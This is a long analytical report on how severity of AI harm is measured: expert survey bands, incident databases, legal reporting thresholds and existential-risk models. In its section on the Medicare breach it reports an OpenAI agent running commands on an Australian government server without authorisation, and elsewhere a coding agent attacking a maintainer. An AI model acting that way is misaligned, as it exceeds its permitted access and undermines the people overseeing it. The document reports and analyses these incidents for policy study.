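| 20, 15, 55, 10, 0% | 2.55 | 65% | 0% | about 1,000 |
| 50, 25, 10, 5, 10% | 2.00 | 25% | 10% | 8.9 million |

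The risk in the middle row ties for first on mean rank and has the highest probability of substantial harm or worse, but its expected deaths are thousands of times lower than those of the other two. The risk in the bottom row is last on mean rank and on that probability, but has the highest expected deaths.

The mean rank counts every step up the scale as equally bad. Moving one percentage point of probability from substantial to severe adds 0.01 to the mean rank and about 100 expected deaths. Moving one point from severe to catastrophic also adds 0.01 but nearly 900,000 expected deaths. The probability of substantial harm or worse is also flawed because it counts all harms at or above its threshold equally. In the example, it would still be 50% if every severe or catastrophic outcome became an accident with a handful of deaths.

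Averaging ranks is still a reasonable way to describe the severity that experts expect, and it suits someone who wants to know what to prepare for in a typical future. The bands cover many orders of magnitude, so the mean rank works roughly like an average of the exponents, and a small chance of extreme harm doesn't dominate the result. A funder who wants to minimise expected deaths should look at the top band instead, and needs to know much more about it than one probability, because its death tolls span a factor of 8,000. The survey doesn't separate a disaster that kills 2 million people from one that kills everybody.

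### Where catastrophe begins

The discussion so far defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, but an expert could also have had a financial loss in mind. The team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud found this too low. Some estimates already put the yearly damage from certain risks above $10 billion. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe band at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls in no band. The team judged that adding a sixth level would burden the experts without improving precision much.

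The gap could matter a lot. If financial losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1, 90% of losses above $10 billion fall in the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Experts who rounded these losses up would report a chance of catastrophe 10 times as high as experts who rounded them down. With an index of 0.5, 68% fall in the gap, and the reported chance would be about 3 times as high.

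The new threshold is still low compared with the one for deaths, as the lower edges of the bands show.

| Band | Deaths at the lower edge | Loss at the lower edge | Loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

To keep the ratio of the lower bands, the dollar threshold for the catastrophic band would have to be $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. If a life is worth $10 million, a round figure close to what US agencies use, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the current dollar threshold for the same band. At that value, a disaster that kills 50,000 people is as bad as a loss of $500 billion, but the scale rates the deaths as severe and the financial loss as catastrophic.

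Experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so the estimated chance of catastrophe depends largely on the easiest threshold to reach, which for many risks is probably the financial one. The thresholds for other kinds of harm don't match well either. A leak of 2 million people's data counts as severe, as do accidents with hundreds of deaths, while election interference counts as minor. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

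The survey's wording also leaves open whether to add up harm over the five years or consider the worst single incident. One expert on discrimination put the economic damage at more than $2 billion a year and doubted that pragmatic mitigations could keep it below $20 billion a year. A single year's loss of $20 billion falls in the gap, but five years of such losses total $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophe. Adding up the harm can therefore put years of biased loan and hiring decisions in the same band as a pandemic.

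The comparison with wars suggests that many experts weren't thinking of single incidents with a million deaths. Suppose that deaths per AI incident followed a power law with a tail index of 0.6, as deaths in wars roughly do. A 21.5% chance of at least one incident with more than a million deaths in five years would then imply about 60 incidents that each kill at least 100 people over the same period, or one a month. Experts who expected mass deaths without so many smaller disasters must have assumed a much heavier tail. That is possible for an engineered pandemic but seems unlikely for false information, where the same calculation gives about 34 such incidents.

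Some of the harm might also happen without AI. Grilo, who started the dispute over small and large wars, raised this in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the survey. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might only be associated with existing risks because people are building it into practically everything. The survey has no estimates of risk from all sources for comparison, which is a particular problem for broad categories like inequality and unemployment.

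The figures for the 24 risks are also hard to combine. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports the researchers' warning against doing so, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could belong both to weapons and cyberattacks and to dangerous capabilities, so adding the two risks' expected deaths would count the same pandemic twice. Probabilities are no easier to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent.

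### Comparing the survey with forecasts

Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. They attribute the difference to a stricter definition of catastrophe, which one tournament set at 800 million deaths.

The difference in thresholds could explain some of the gap or nearly all of it. With a tail index of 0.6, exceeding 1 million deaths is about 55 times as likely as exceeding 800 million. Multiplying the tournament figures by 55 gives a range of 0.6% to 19%. The top of that range is fairly close to the survey's highest-rated risks, but the bottom is far below every risk in the survey. The comparison therefore can't show whether the experts were too pessimistic.

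It is also loose because the 800-million threshold counts only deaths, while experts in the survey could rate a risk as catastrophic based on any of ten kinds of harm. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and they rated the areas they worked on. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

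They also say that the survey's probabilities are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. But the question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the survey's and its threshold for money is twice as high, so similar probabilities don't show that the forecasts agree about the risk of catastrophe.

### Do five bands pull answers towards 20%?

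An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five bands might start with 20 points in each. If the expert then adjusts too little, some of the 20 points stay in the top band no matter how unlikely a catastrophe is. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the probability people give to an outcome depends on how the questioner divides the possibilities.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, demonstrated the effect in five studies. They found it for separate events and for continuous quantities divided into ranges, and severity bands are ranges of this kind. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

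The effect also appears when people have money at stake. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), studied prediction markets, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. They found partition dependence in a two-hour laboratory experiment and in a several-week field experiment on basketball and World Cup football. Data from markets where well-informed professionals traded on economic statistics were also consistent with it.

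Their fourth source was horse racing. An even split gives each horse a 20% chance in a field of five and 10% in a field of ten, so the pull toward an even split should make bettors overrate long shots more in small fields. Data on 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001 showed this pattern, according to Caltech, where Camerer works. Other theories could explain any one of the four results, but the researchers argue that none explains all four.

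In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich found that the wording of a question could change which possibilities people counted. When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, people may think of two outcomes, yes and no, and start from a probability of 1/2. When asked which day will be hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, they may start from 1/7. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, mostly reproduced these results, but the effects were weaker and some items failed to replicate.

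The survey's format may strengthen the pull toward an even split, because dividing 100 points resembles dividing a budget. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) showed that people who divide money among beneficiaries also tend to spread it evenly over whatever groups they see, though less so when they have experience or strong preferences. A funder who divides a budget between minor, serious and catastrophic incidents could make the same mistake and give each about a third.

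### How much the pull could explain

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model in which a person's answer is a mixture of their real belief and an even split across the bands. For five bands, the answer is w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief, where w is the weight on the even split. The table shows the beliefs this formula implies for the survey's averages, using two illustrative values of w that were not measured.

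| Average answer for the catastrophic band | Belief if w is 10% | Belief if w is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the survey's floor) | 3.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| 12.8% (false information) | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 16.6% (competitive dynamics) | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | 21.7% | 22.0% |

With a weight of 25%, experts who thought catastrophe impossible would still report a 5% chance, so the pull alone could explain why every risk got at least 5%. It can't explain the highest figures, for dangerous capabilities and weapons, because these are above 20% and the pull would have lowered them slightly. The pull also narrows the differences between risks. The reported chance of catastrophe is 1.7 times as high for dangerous capabilities as for false information, and would be 2.1 times as high after correction with the higher weight.

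For a funder who multiplies probability by deaths, the distortion is worst for the least likely catastrophes. If experts believed in a 0.1% chance, a weight of only 10% on an even split across the five bands would raise their answer to about 2.1%. With the midpoint of 89 million deaths, expected deaths would rise from about 89,000 to 1.9 million, and they would rise again each time someone added a category to the list of risks.

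The severity scale has no column for AI welfare, meaning harm to AI systems that might be sentient, so the team told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement of how much the risk mattered. AI welfare still got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which looks like the result of confused experts spreading their points across the bands.

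The pull was probably weaker for the other risks. The experts rated only areas they knew, and Fox and Clemen found that knowledge reduces the bias. The bands also came with concrete descriptions. When the experts considered mitigations, their average for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to about 7%, so they were responding to more than the number of bands. For that question, w can't have been above 35%, because the average would then have been higher.

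Expertise is only a partial defence, though. A specialist in AI-assisted cyberattacks may understand how such attacks work without knowing how often they will cause losses above $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues say that the lack of historical base rates makes probabilities for risks such as misalignment especially hard to calibrate.

The rounds of feedback probably had limited benefit. Experts could read each other's reasons and correct misunderstandings, which should have reduced random error. But everyone saw the same five bands, so a shared bias would look like agreement. In later rounds, the survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved effort but made it easy to keep a first guess.

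Disagreement among experts could instead explain the 5% floor. The reported figures are averages, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. In a panel of 34, two people who answered 85% would produce an average of 5% even if everyone else answered zero. The floor would then come from a few very worried experts rather than a pull on everyone's answers. The individual answers are public, so a researcher could check which pattern fits each risk.

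Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies", and list framing effects among the possible biases. They use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that level.

A direct test would be to give some experts a different set of bands. If the survey split the catastrophic band at 100 million deaths, an even split over the six bands would put 33% above a million deaths instead of 20%. With a weight of 25% on the even split, the floor would rise from 5% to about 8%, even though the risks were the same. If experts gave the two new bands the same total as the old one, that would be good evidence that their answers reflect what they believe about catastrophe.

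## AI incident records and legal thresholds

The experts in the survey estimated future harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains, is one of the main public records of harm that AI has already caused. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review the submissions and file all reports about the same event under a single incident number.

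The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the website Globaia. The total is now about 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Although that is far more than the 95 wars in Clauset's data, a regulator still can't reliably tell from these records which severity band does the most harm, because the number of incidents of each kind depends heavily on what journalists cover and what the database's editors look for.

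### What one incident number covers

Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's regular summaries, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme.

| Theme | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
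| Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots, self-harm and violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that these numbers don't measure how often each harm occurred. Reports of fake election videos in Kosovo had prompted him to search the country's local news and work backwards. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 political incidents, and without those 14, political influence would drop from second place to a tie for sixth. The incidents' dates also vary, and one of the new entries is a wrongful arrest from 2021.

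Each numbered incident counts once, whatever its size. The same batch includes a graduation ceremony where an AI system skipped and misread names, the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users, and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Among the scams, a man in India lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, while one platform reportedly served scam networks that took in $75 million.

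Fraud and deepfake cases dominate the database. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud is probably growing, but a celebrity deepfake is also easy for the news to cover, while a hospital algorithm that gives slightly worse advice to thousands of patients may never make the news.

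Some entries may not involve AI harm in a strict sense. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) count a harm as AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. Annotators found that 14 of 16 law enforcement incidents met CSET's definition, but only 6 of 15 education incidents did, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

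This test can move an incident across several severity bands. Another 2026 entry concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people there. Nobody knows how many of them a better alert would have saved, so a rater could defend attributing anywhere from a handful to thousands of deaths to the failure.

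### Rating severity with a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the database. It uses 13 categories of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Mylius describes how he built the first version in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). A language model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them and lists the harms. In a separate step, the model rates each harm using only that list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in news reports had led the model to misclassify incidents.

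MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that every incident gets a rating in every category, and that "negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that type. A robotaxi crash, for example, will usually be negligible for privacy and for democracy. Anyone who wants one severity figure per incident therefore has to combine the ratings, and the tracker's charts offer the highest rating in any category. The expert survey used the same rule, which has the same weakness here. Mylius doesn't claim that a given level is equally bad in every category, so a count of "severe" incidents may add up harms that are not equally bad.

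His spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in roughly 20% of incidents. Errors at that rate matter most for the rare, severe bands. Suppose 300 incidents truly belong at level 3 and 20 at level 4, and the model rates 10% of each group one level too high and another 10% one level too low. It then rates 46 incidents as level 4, of which 30 belong at level 3 and only 16 are correctly rated. Nearly two thirds of the incidents in the band don't belong there, and its count is more than twice the true number.

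Human ratings are not a very reliable benchmark either. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, using the ten harm categories the scale had at the time. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models agreed at least that well with the ratings the two reviewers settled on after discussion.

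This is weaker evidence for the models than it sounds. The reviewers wrote the consensus ratings, so each probably agreed with the consensus more than with the other reviewer. A fairer test would compare how well a model and a new human reviewer each match a panel's consensus. The team plans a larger study. For now, the severity levels are good enough for finding serious cases to read, but estimating a severity curve from them would be unwise.

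### The top of the scale

An older set of 100 incidents gives an idea of how severity is distributed. CSET's annotators rated it by hand, using different definitions from the tracker's. AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists these totals:

| Overall severity | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 46 |
| Minor | 19 |
| Moderate | 12 |
| Severe | 6 |
| Unclear or unknown | 16 |

The totals add up to 99, so at most one incident reached the top level, "critical", which covers events that kill or nearly kill many people. The annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents but rated at most seven as severe or critical. Under their definitions, an incident that kills even a few people is severe, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower or unclear rating, even though two people classified each incident and others reviewed their work.

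No incident in the larger database comes close to the million deaths that defined a catastrophe in the expert survey, but this doesn't show that such events are too rare to worry about. If each incident had a 0.19% chance of being catastrophic, 1,600 incidents would still pass without a catastrophe about 5% of the time. At 362 incidents a year, that chance would mean about two catastrophes every three years. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the incident count alone can't rule it out. The calculation treats incidents as independent and equally risky, although many of the 1,600 involved systems far weaker than today's.

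The tracker also misses harm that builds up gradually, because it rates individual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the example of workers losing their jobs to automation. If AI cost a million people 5% of their income each, the total would be enormous, but there might be no single event to report. Disaster databases have a different gap, because they leave out events below an entry threshold, and lowering a threshold wouldn't help the tracker capture gradual harm.

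### Harm that happened and harm that could have happened

A severity rating can describe what an incident did or what it could have done. In definitions published in 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, gives the two separate names:

- An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly cause an incident.
- An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property.
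- A serious AI incident causes a death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave harm of another kind.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope with its own resources.

The OECD sets no minimum number of deaths for a disaster. An incident that a large country could cope with might be a disaster in a small one.

Hoffmann and Frase similarly distinguish a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which harm had a reasonable probability of occurring. A near miss is a harm issue where the danger was imminent. CSET's older severity scale counted an incident as severe if people "were or were almost" gravely injured or killed, so a robotaxi that killed a pedestrian and one that braked just in time could get the same rating. The annotators marked 41 of the 100 incidents as having caused harm and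 15 as near misses, and couldn't tell for the other 44.

Rating an incident by the harm it could have caused, instead of the harm it did cause, can change its band by two levels or more. In one case Gomez and colleagues examined, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but Gomez and colleagues judged that an attacker could have caused harm at level 4 or 5.

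### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

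According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He added that there might be more serious implications in other areas, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

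These statements are consistent, because Marles described the harm that occurred and Albanese was also considering what a similar agent might do next time. The breach belongs at or near the bottom of a scale of actual harm. Its potential severity depends on what else the agent might have done and on facts about the server, such as whether someone who controlled it could have reached patient records.

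For setting priorities, expected harm is more useful to a regulator than actual or worst-case harm. Suppose that one in 500 breaches of a patient-records server by AI agents would expose the records of 5 million patients and the rest would do no harm. The expected harm would be 10,000 exposed records per breach. A scale of actual harm would rate 499 of the 500 breaches as negligible, while a worst-case scale would rate every breach as if it had exposed 5 million records. Calculating expected harm requires a probability, which is the hardest part to estimate, but a record of near misses can help by showing how often agents reach the server.

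Australia now plans to make companies report some incidents before anyone is hurt. Its proposed standards would require rapid notice of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). This would cover the Medicare breach whatever its effects, but it could also cover many other incidents. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. If one run in a million involved misaligned behaviour, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Officials would need a severity scale to decide which to read first, presumably one based on potential harm.

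### Where laws and companies draw the line

Most existing rules depend on actual harm or on the risk of harm above a stated size. The table compares some of the main definitions.

| Definition | People | Money or property |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | one death, or serious harm to one person's health | serious harm to property, with no figure |
| Catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion |
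| Critical harm, New York's RAISE Act as first passed | at least 100 deaths or serious injuries | at least $1 billion |
| Severe harm, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Catastrophic risk, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | thousands of deaths | hundreds of billions of dollars |

New York later amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Under the act's original wording, an incident that killed 70 people would have counted as catastrophic under California's law but fallen below New York's threshold.

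The EU's definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure and ten to report a death.

California's law also limits which causes of harm count. SB 53 covers a catastrophe only if it arises from a single incident in which the model helps someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The deaths of 1,000 patients from a medical chatbot's bad advice wouldn't meet the definition. Yet some incidents are reportable well below 50 deaths, since one death or injury is enough if the developer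 has lost control of the model. According to Gomez and colleagues, the law's only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

The Medicare breach caused no deaths and no known property damage, so it doesn't reach any of the numerical thresholds in the table. If California's reporting duty had applied, OpenAI would have missed the deadline of 15 days after discovery. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 29 days later.

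Dividing each definition's financial threshold by its number of people shows how much financial damage it treats as equivalent to harming one person. The figure is $20 million for California, $10 million for New York's original definition, and around $100 million for the two companies, assuming that "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean similar multiples. If a life is worth about $10 million, financial harm has to be twice as bad as deadly harm to count in California, and about ten times as bad to count for the companies. In the expert survey, financial harm qualified more easily than deaths, because the financial threshold for catastrophe was only $100,000 per death. The same economic disaster could therefore be catastrophic in the survey and fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

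### How an at-least threshold sorts incidents

All these definitions use the cumulative framing, so they don't distinguish between harms above their thresholds. Under California's definition, a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI system that kills 60 people and one that kills 6 million both qualify as catastrophic.

The definition can produce odd results just below its thresholds, because an attack has to pass either the limit for people or the limit for money, and the two harms aren't added together. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property isn't catastrophic, even though it does $1.35 billion of harm if each life is valued at $10 million. At the same value per life, an attack that kills 51 people and damages nothing does only $510 million of harm, but it counts as catastrophic.

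The single-incident rule matters more, because harms from separate incidents are not added together. Forty unrelated attacks that each kill 40 people would kill 1,600 in total, but none would qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a scam that used AI to steal $25.6 million. It would take 40 scams of that size to exceed $1 billion, and they would still count as separate incidents.

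How much harm a threshold misses depends on how severity is distributed across incidents. The next table assumes that deaths per incident follow a power law from one death up to 8 billion. It shows what share of fatal incidents, and what share of all deaths, a threshold would capture.

| Tail index | Incidents with at least 50 deaths | Their share of deaths | Incidents with at least 1,000 deaths | Their share of deaths |
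|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | 1.6% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 83% | 0.1% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 14% | 0.003% | 3% |

If AI incidents resemble whole wars, with a tail index near 0.6, regulators could use a threshold of 50 deaths to learn about nearly all the deaths while companies reported fewer than one fatal incident in ten. The same threshold would miss 86% of the deaths if AI incidents resemble terrorist attacks, with an index near 1.5. Legislators who set such a threshold are in effect assuming a heavy tail, but nobody knows the tail index for AI incidents, and the incident database can't supply it for the reasons above.

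### The case for a clear number

That may be a reasonable bet, and a reporting threshold can be useful without ranking harms correctly. If the law sets a number, a company knows when it has to report and a court can decide whether it failed to. The EU's wording is harder to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that "serious harm to a person's health" assumes a measurable standard of seriousness, which developers don't have. To apply the clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to work out which EU laws are relevant, what would breach each of them, and how a breach would appear in its own data.

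A high threshold also keeps the number of reports manageable. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A law that required a separate report on each of them would overwhelm the regulator. Companies can still share smaller incidents and near misses through voluntary channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* discusses both voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds as design choices that suit some situations better than others.

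A numerical threshold is only as clear as the data behind it. If someone uses a model's advice to build a weapon, the developer may see the conversation but not the deaths. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry. Developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it, while the people who could measure the harm never see what triggered it. A rule that applies only once there are 51 casualties is easy to enforce but comes too late to prevent them.

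Thresholds can also affect which harms companies try to prevent. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as the law defines them. A safety team with limited time will naturally start with the risks named in the law. Putting 60 deaths and 6 million in the same class is a much bigger problem for a team choosing between projects than for someone deciding whether to file a report, so the team needs severity bands above the legal threshold as well as below it.

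### Escalation across borders

A company in one country can cause harm in another, as the Medicare breach showed, so some incidents need a response from several governments. In 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for deciding which ones. An assessor works through the criteria in order and classifies each incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

The assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that no legal exemption applies, such as the one for military use. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. This rule is based on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report from the first case.

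For everything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and groups them, then rates the severity of the group, or of the single incident if there is no pattern. Severe or catastrophic harm leads to escalation if containing it requires international cooperation. The remaining criteria cover near misses and irreversible harm that affects other countries. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers or countries may share. Gomez and Machado, summarizing the proposal in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that the early triggers exist because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the model to the harm.

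Grouping related incidents is the main difference from California's rule, and it has a precedent in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes banks and other financial firms combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Its thresholds are also far lower than California's, including 100,000 affected clients or a financial impact of €100,000.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A high death toll doesn't guarantee attention under these criteria. One of the three incidents that led to no action was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, which the assessors dropped at the exemption stage before rating its severity.

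The Medicare breach wasn't among the ten cases tested, and the criteria don't settle how it would be handled. If an agent breaking into a government server counts as a loss of developer control, the case goes straight to escalation. If not, the harm is too slight to escalate, and the breach would probably lead to an alert as a near miss. The closest case tested, in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, led to an alert.

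The severity ratings in the test were less firm than the flowchart suggests. Gomez and colleagues report that two of the escalated cases, the sexual deepfakes made with Grok and the psychological harm to chatbot users, reached the severe level once assessors looked at the whole pattern. But they also say that neither case reached that level in any single category when measured against the scale's written descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those scores up. The assessors evidently had to use their own judgement, and others might have decided differently.

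Psychological harm is also difficult to fit to incident thresholds because it is ongoing, which Gomez and colleagues call a standing condition. A threshold for severe incidents would always be met if 500,000 affected users a week counted as one incident, and never met if each user counted separately. They suggest following the example of banks, which accept a certain level of fraud and act when losses exceed it. An AI regulator could set a similar tolerance for the share of users at risk. If that share rose from 0.07% to 0.09%, about 140,000 more people would be affected each week, and the increase could trigger a review without anyone identifying an individual incident.

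This approach can treat today's harm as normal, because a rule that responds only to increases would never flag a rate that is already too high. Gomez and colleagues also allow for fixed limits in particular categories, which would solve this if regulators could agree on them. Regulators would first need comparable data. OpenAI measures signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures how often its chatbot might disempower users, so their figures can't be added together or compared.

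## Forecasts of human extinction from AI

No AI incident has come close to killing everyone, so a funder can't tell from incident records how much to worry about extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. His maxipok rule, which doesn't depend on incident records, is that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without such a catastrophe. He had earlier argued that for some utilitarians, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes.

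Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, is the cumulative framing with a single threshold at the top of the severity scale. Under this rule, a pandemic that kills 3 billion people counts as an OK outcome if the survivors can rebuild.

Vasco Grilo's 2024 post, which contained the calculation about war deaths, mainly challenged this rule. He accepted that saving a life could matter more the closer a catastrophe comes to causing extinction, but argued that the probability of a catastrophe falls fast enough with its severity to outweigh this.

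### The population-ratio model

Grilo measured the severity of a catastrophe by dividing the population before it by the population after it. A year without deaths has a ratio of 1, a loss of half of humanity has a ratio of 2, and a loss of 99.9% has a ratio of 1,000. He assumed that the ratio follows a power law and that the value of saving a life is proportional to the ratio, so a life saved when only a thousandth of humanity is left is worth 1,000 times as much as one saved today. He drew the second assumption from the researcher Carl Shulman's idea that one more survivor speeds up humanity's recovery and progress more when there are few others. In Grilo's model, the cost of saving a life is the same at every severity.

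He took the tail index from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, brought together experts on existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance that a catastrophe from AI or any other cause would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 (a ratio of 1.11). They gave a 1% chance of extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors (a ratio of about 2 million). The probability falls ninefold while the ratio grows 1.8 million-fold, which gives a tail index of 0.153. The experts' forecasts of 20% and 6% give a tail index of 0.0835.

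As with war deaths, the expected value per unit of the ratio is proportional to the ratio raised to the power −a, where a is the tail index. With an index of 0.153, the value at a ratio of 1,000 is 34.8% of its level at a ratio of 1. With the experts' index, it is 56.2%. Grilo concluded that saving lives in normal times is better for the long-term future than saving them in catastrophes.

### The same curve in bands

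This is the point-density framing again, and bands reverse the result. The expected value in a band from ratio L to ratio U is the integral of the value of a life times the density:

∫ r × a r^(−a−1) dr = a/(1 − a) × (U^(1−a) − L^(1−a))

With a tail index of 0.153, this gives:

- ratios from 1 to 10 (at least a tenth of humanity survives): 0.181 × (7.03 − 1) = 1.09
- ratios from 1,000 to 10,000 (between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth survives): 0.181 × (2,443 − 348) = 379

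The severe band has about 350 times the expected value of the mild one, whereas Grilo's figure was 0.35 times. The two figures differ by a factor of exactly 1,000 because the severe band is 1,000 times as wide. The ratio is about 350 because a catastrophe in the severe band is about 2.9 times less likely than one in the mild band, but a life saved in it counts 1,000 times as much.

Grilo's version measures the value of being able to save a life if the ratio falls within a slice one unit wide. For a starting population of 8 billion, the slice from 1 to 2 covers every outcome with 4 to 8 billion survivors, while the slice from 1,000 to 1,001 covers outcomes with between 7,992,000 and 8 million survivors, a range of about 8,000 people. The band version measures the value of being able to save a life in any catastrophe that leaves 800,000 to 8 million people, which a planner could at least try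 to do.

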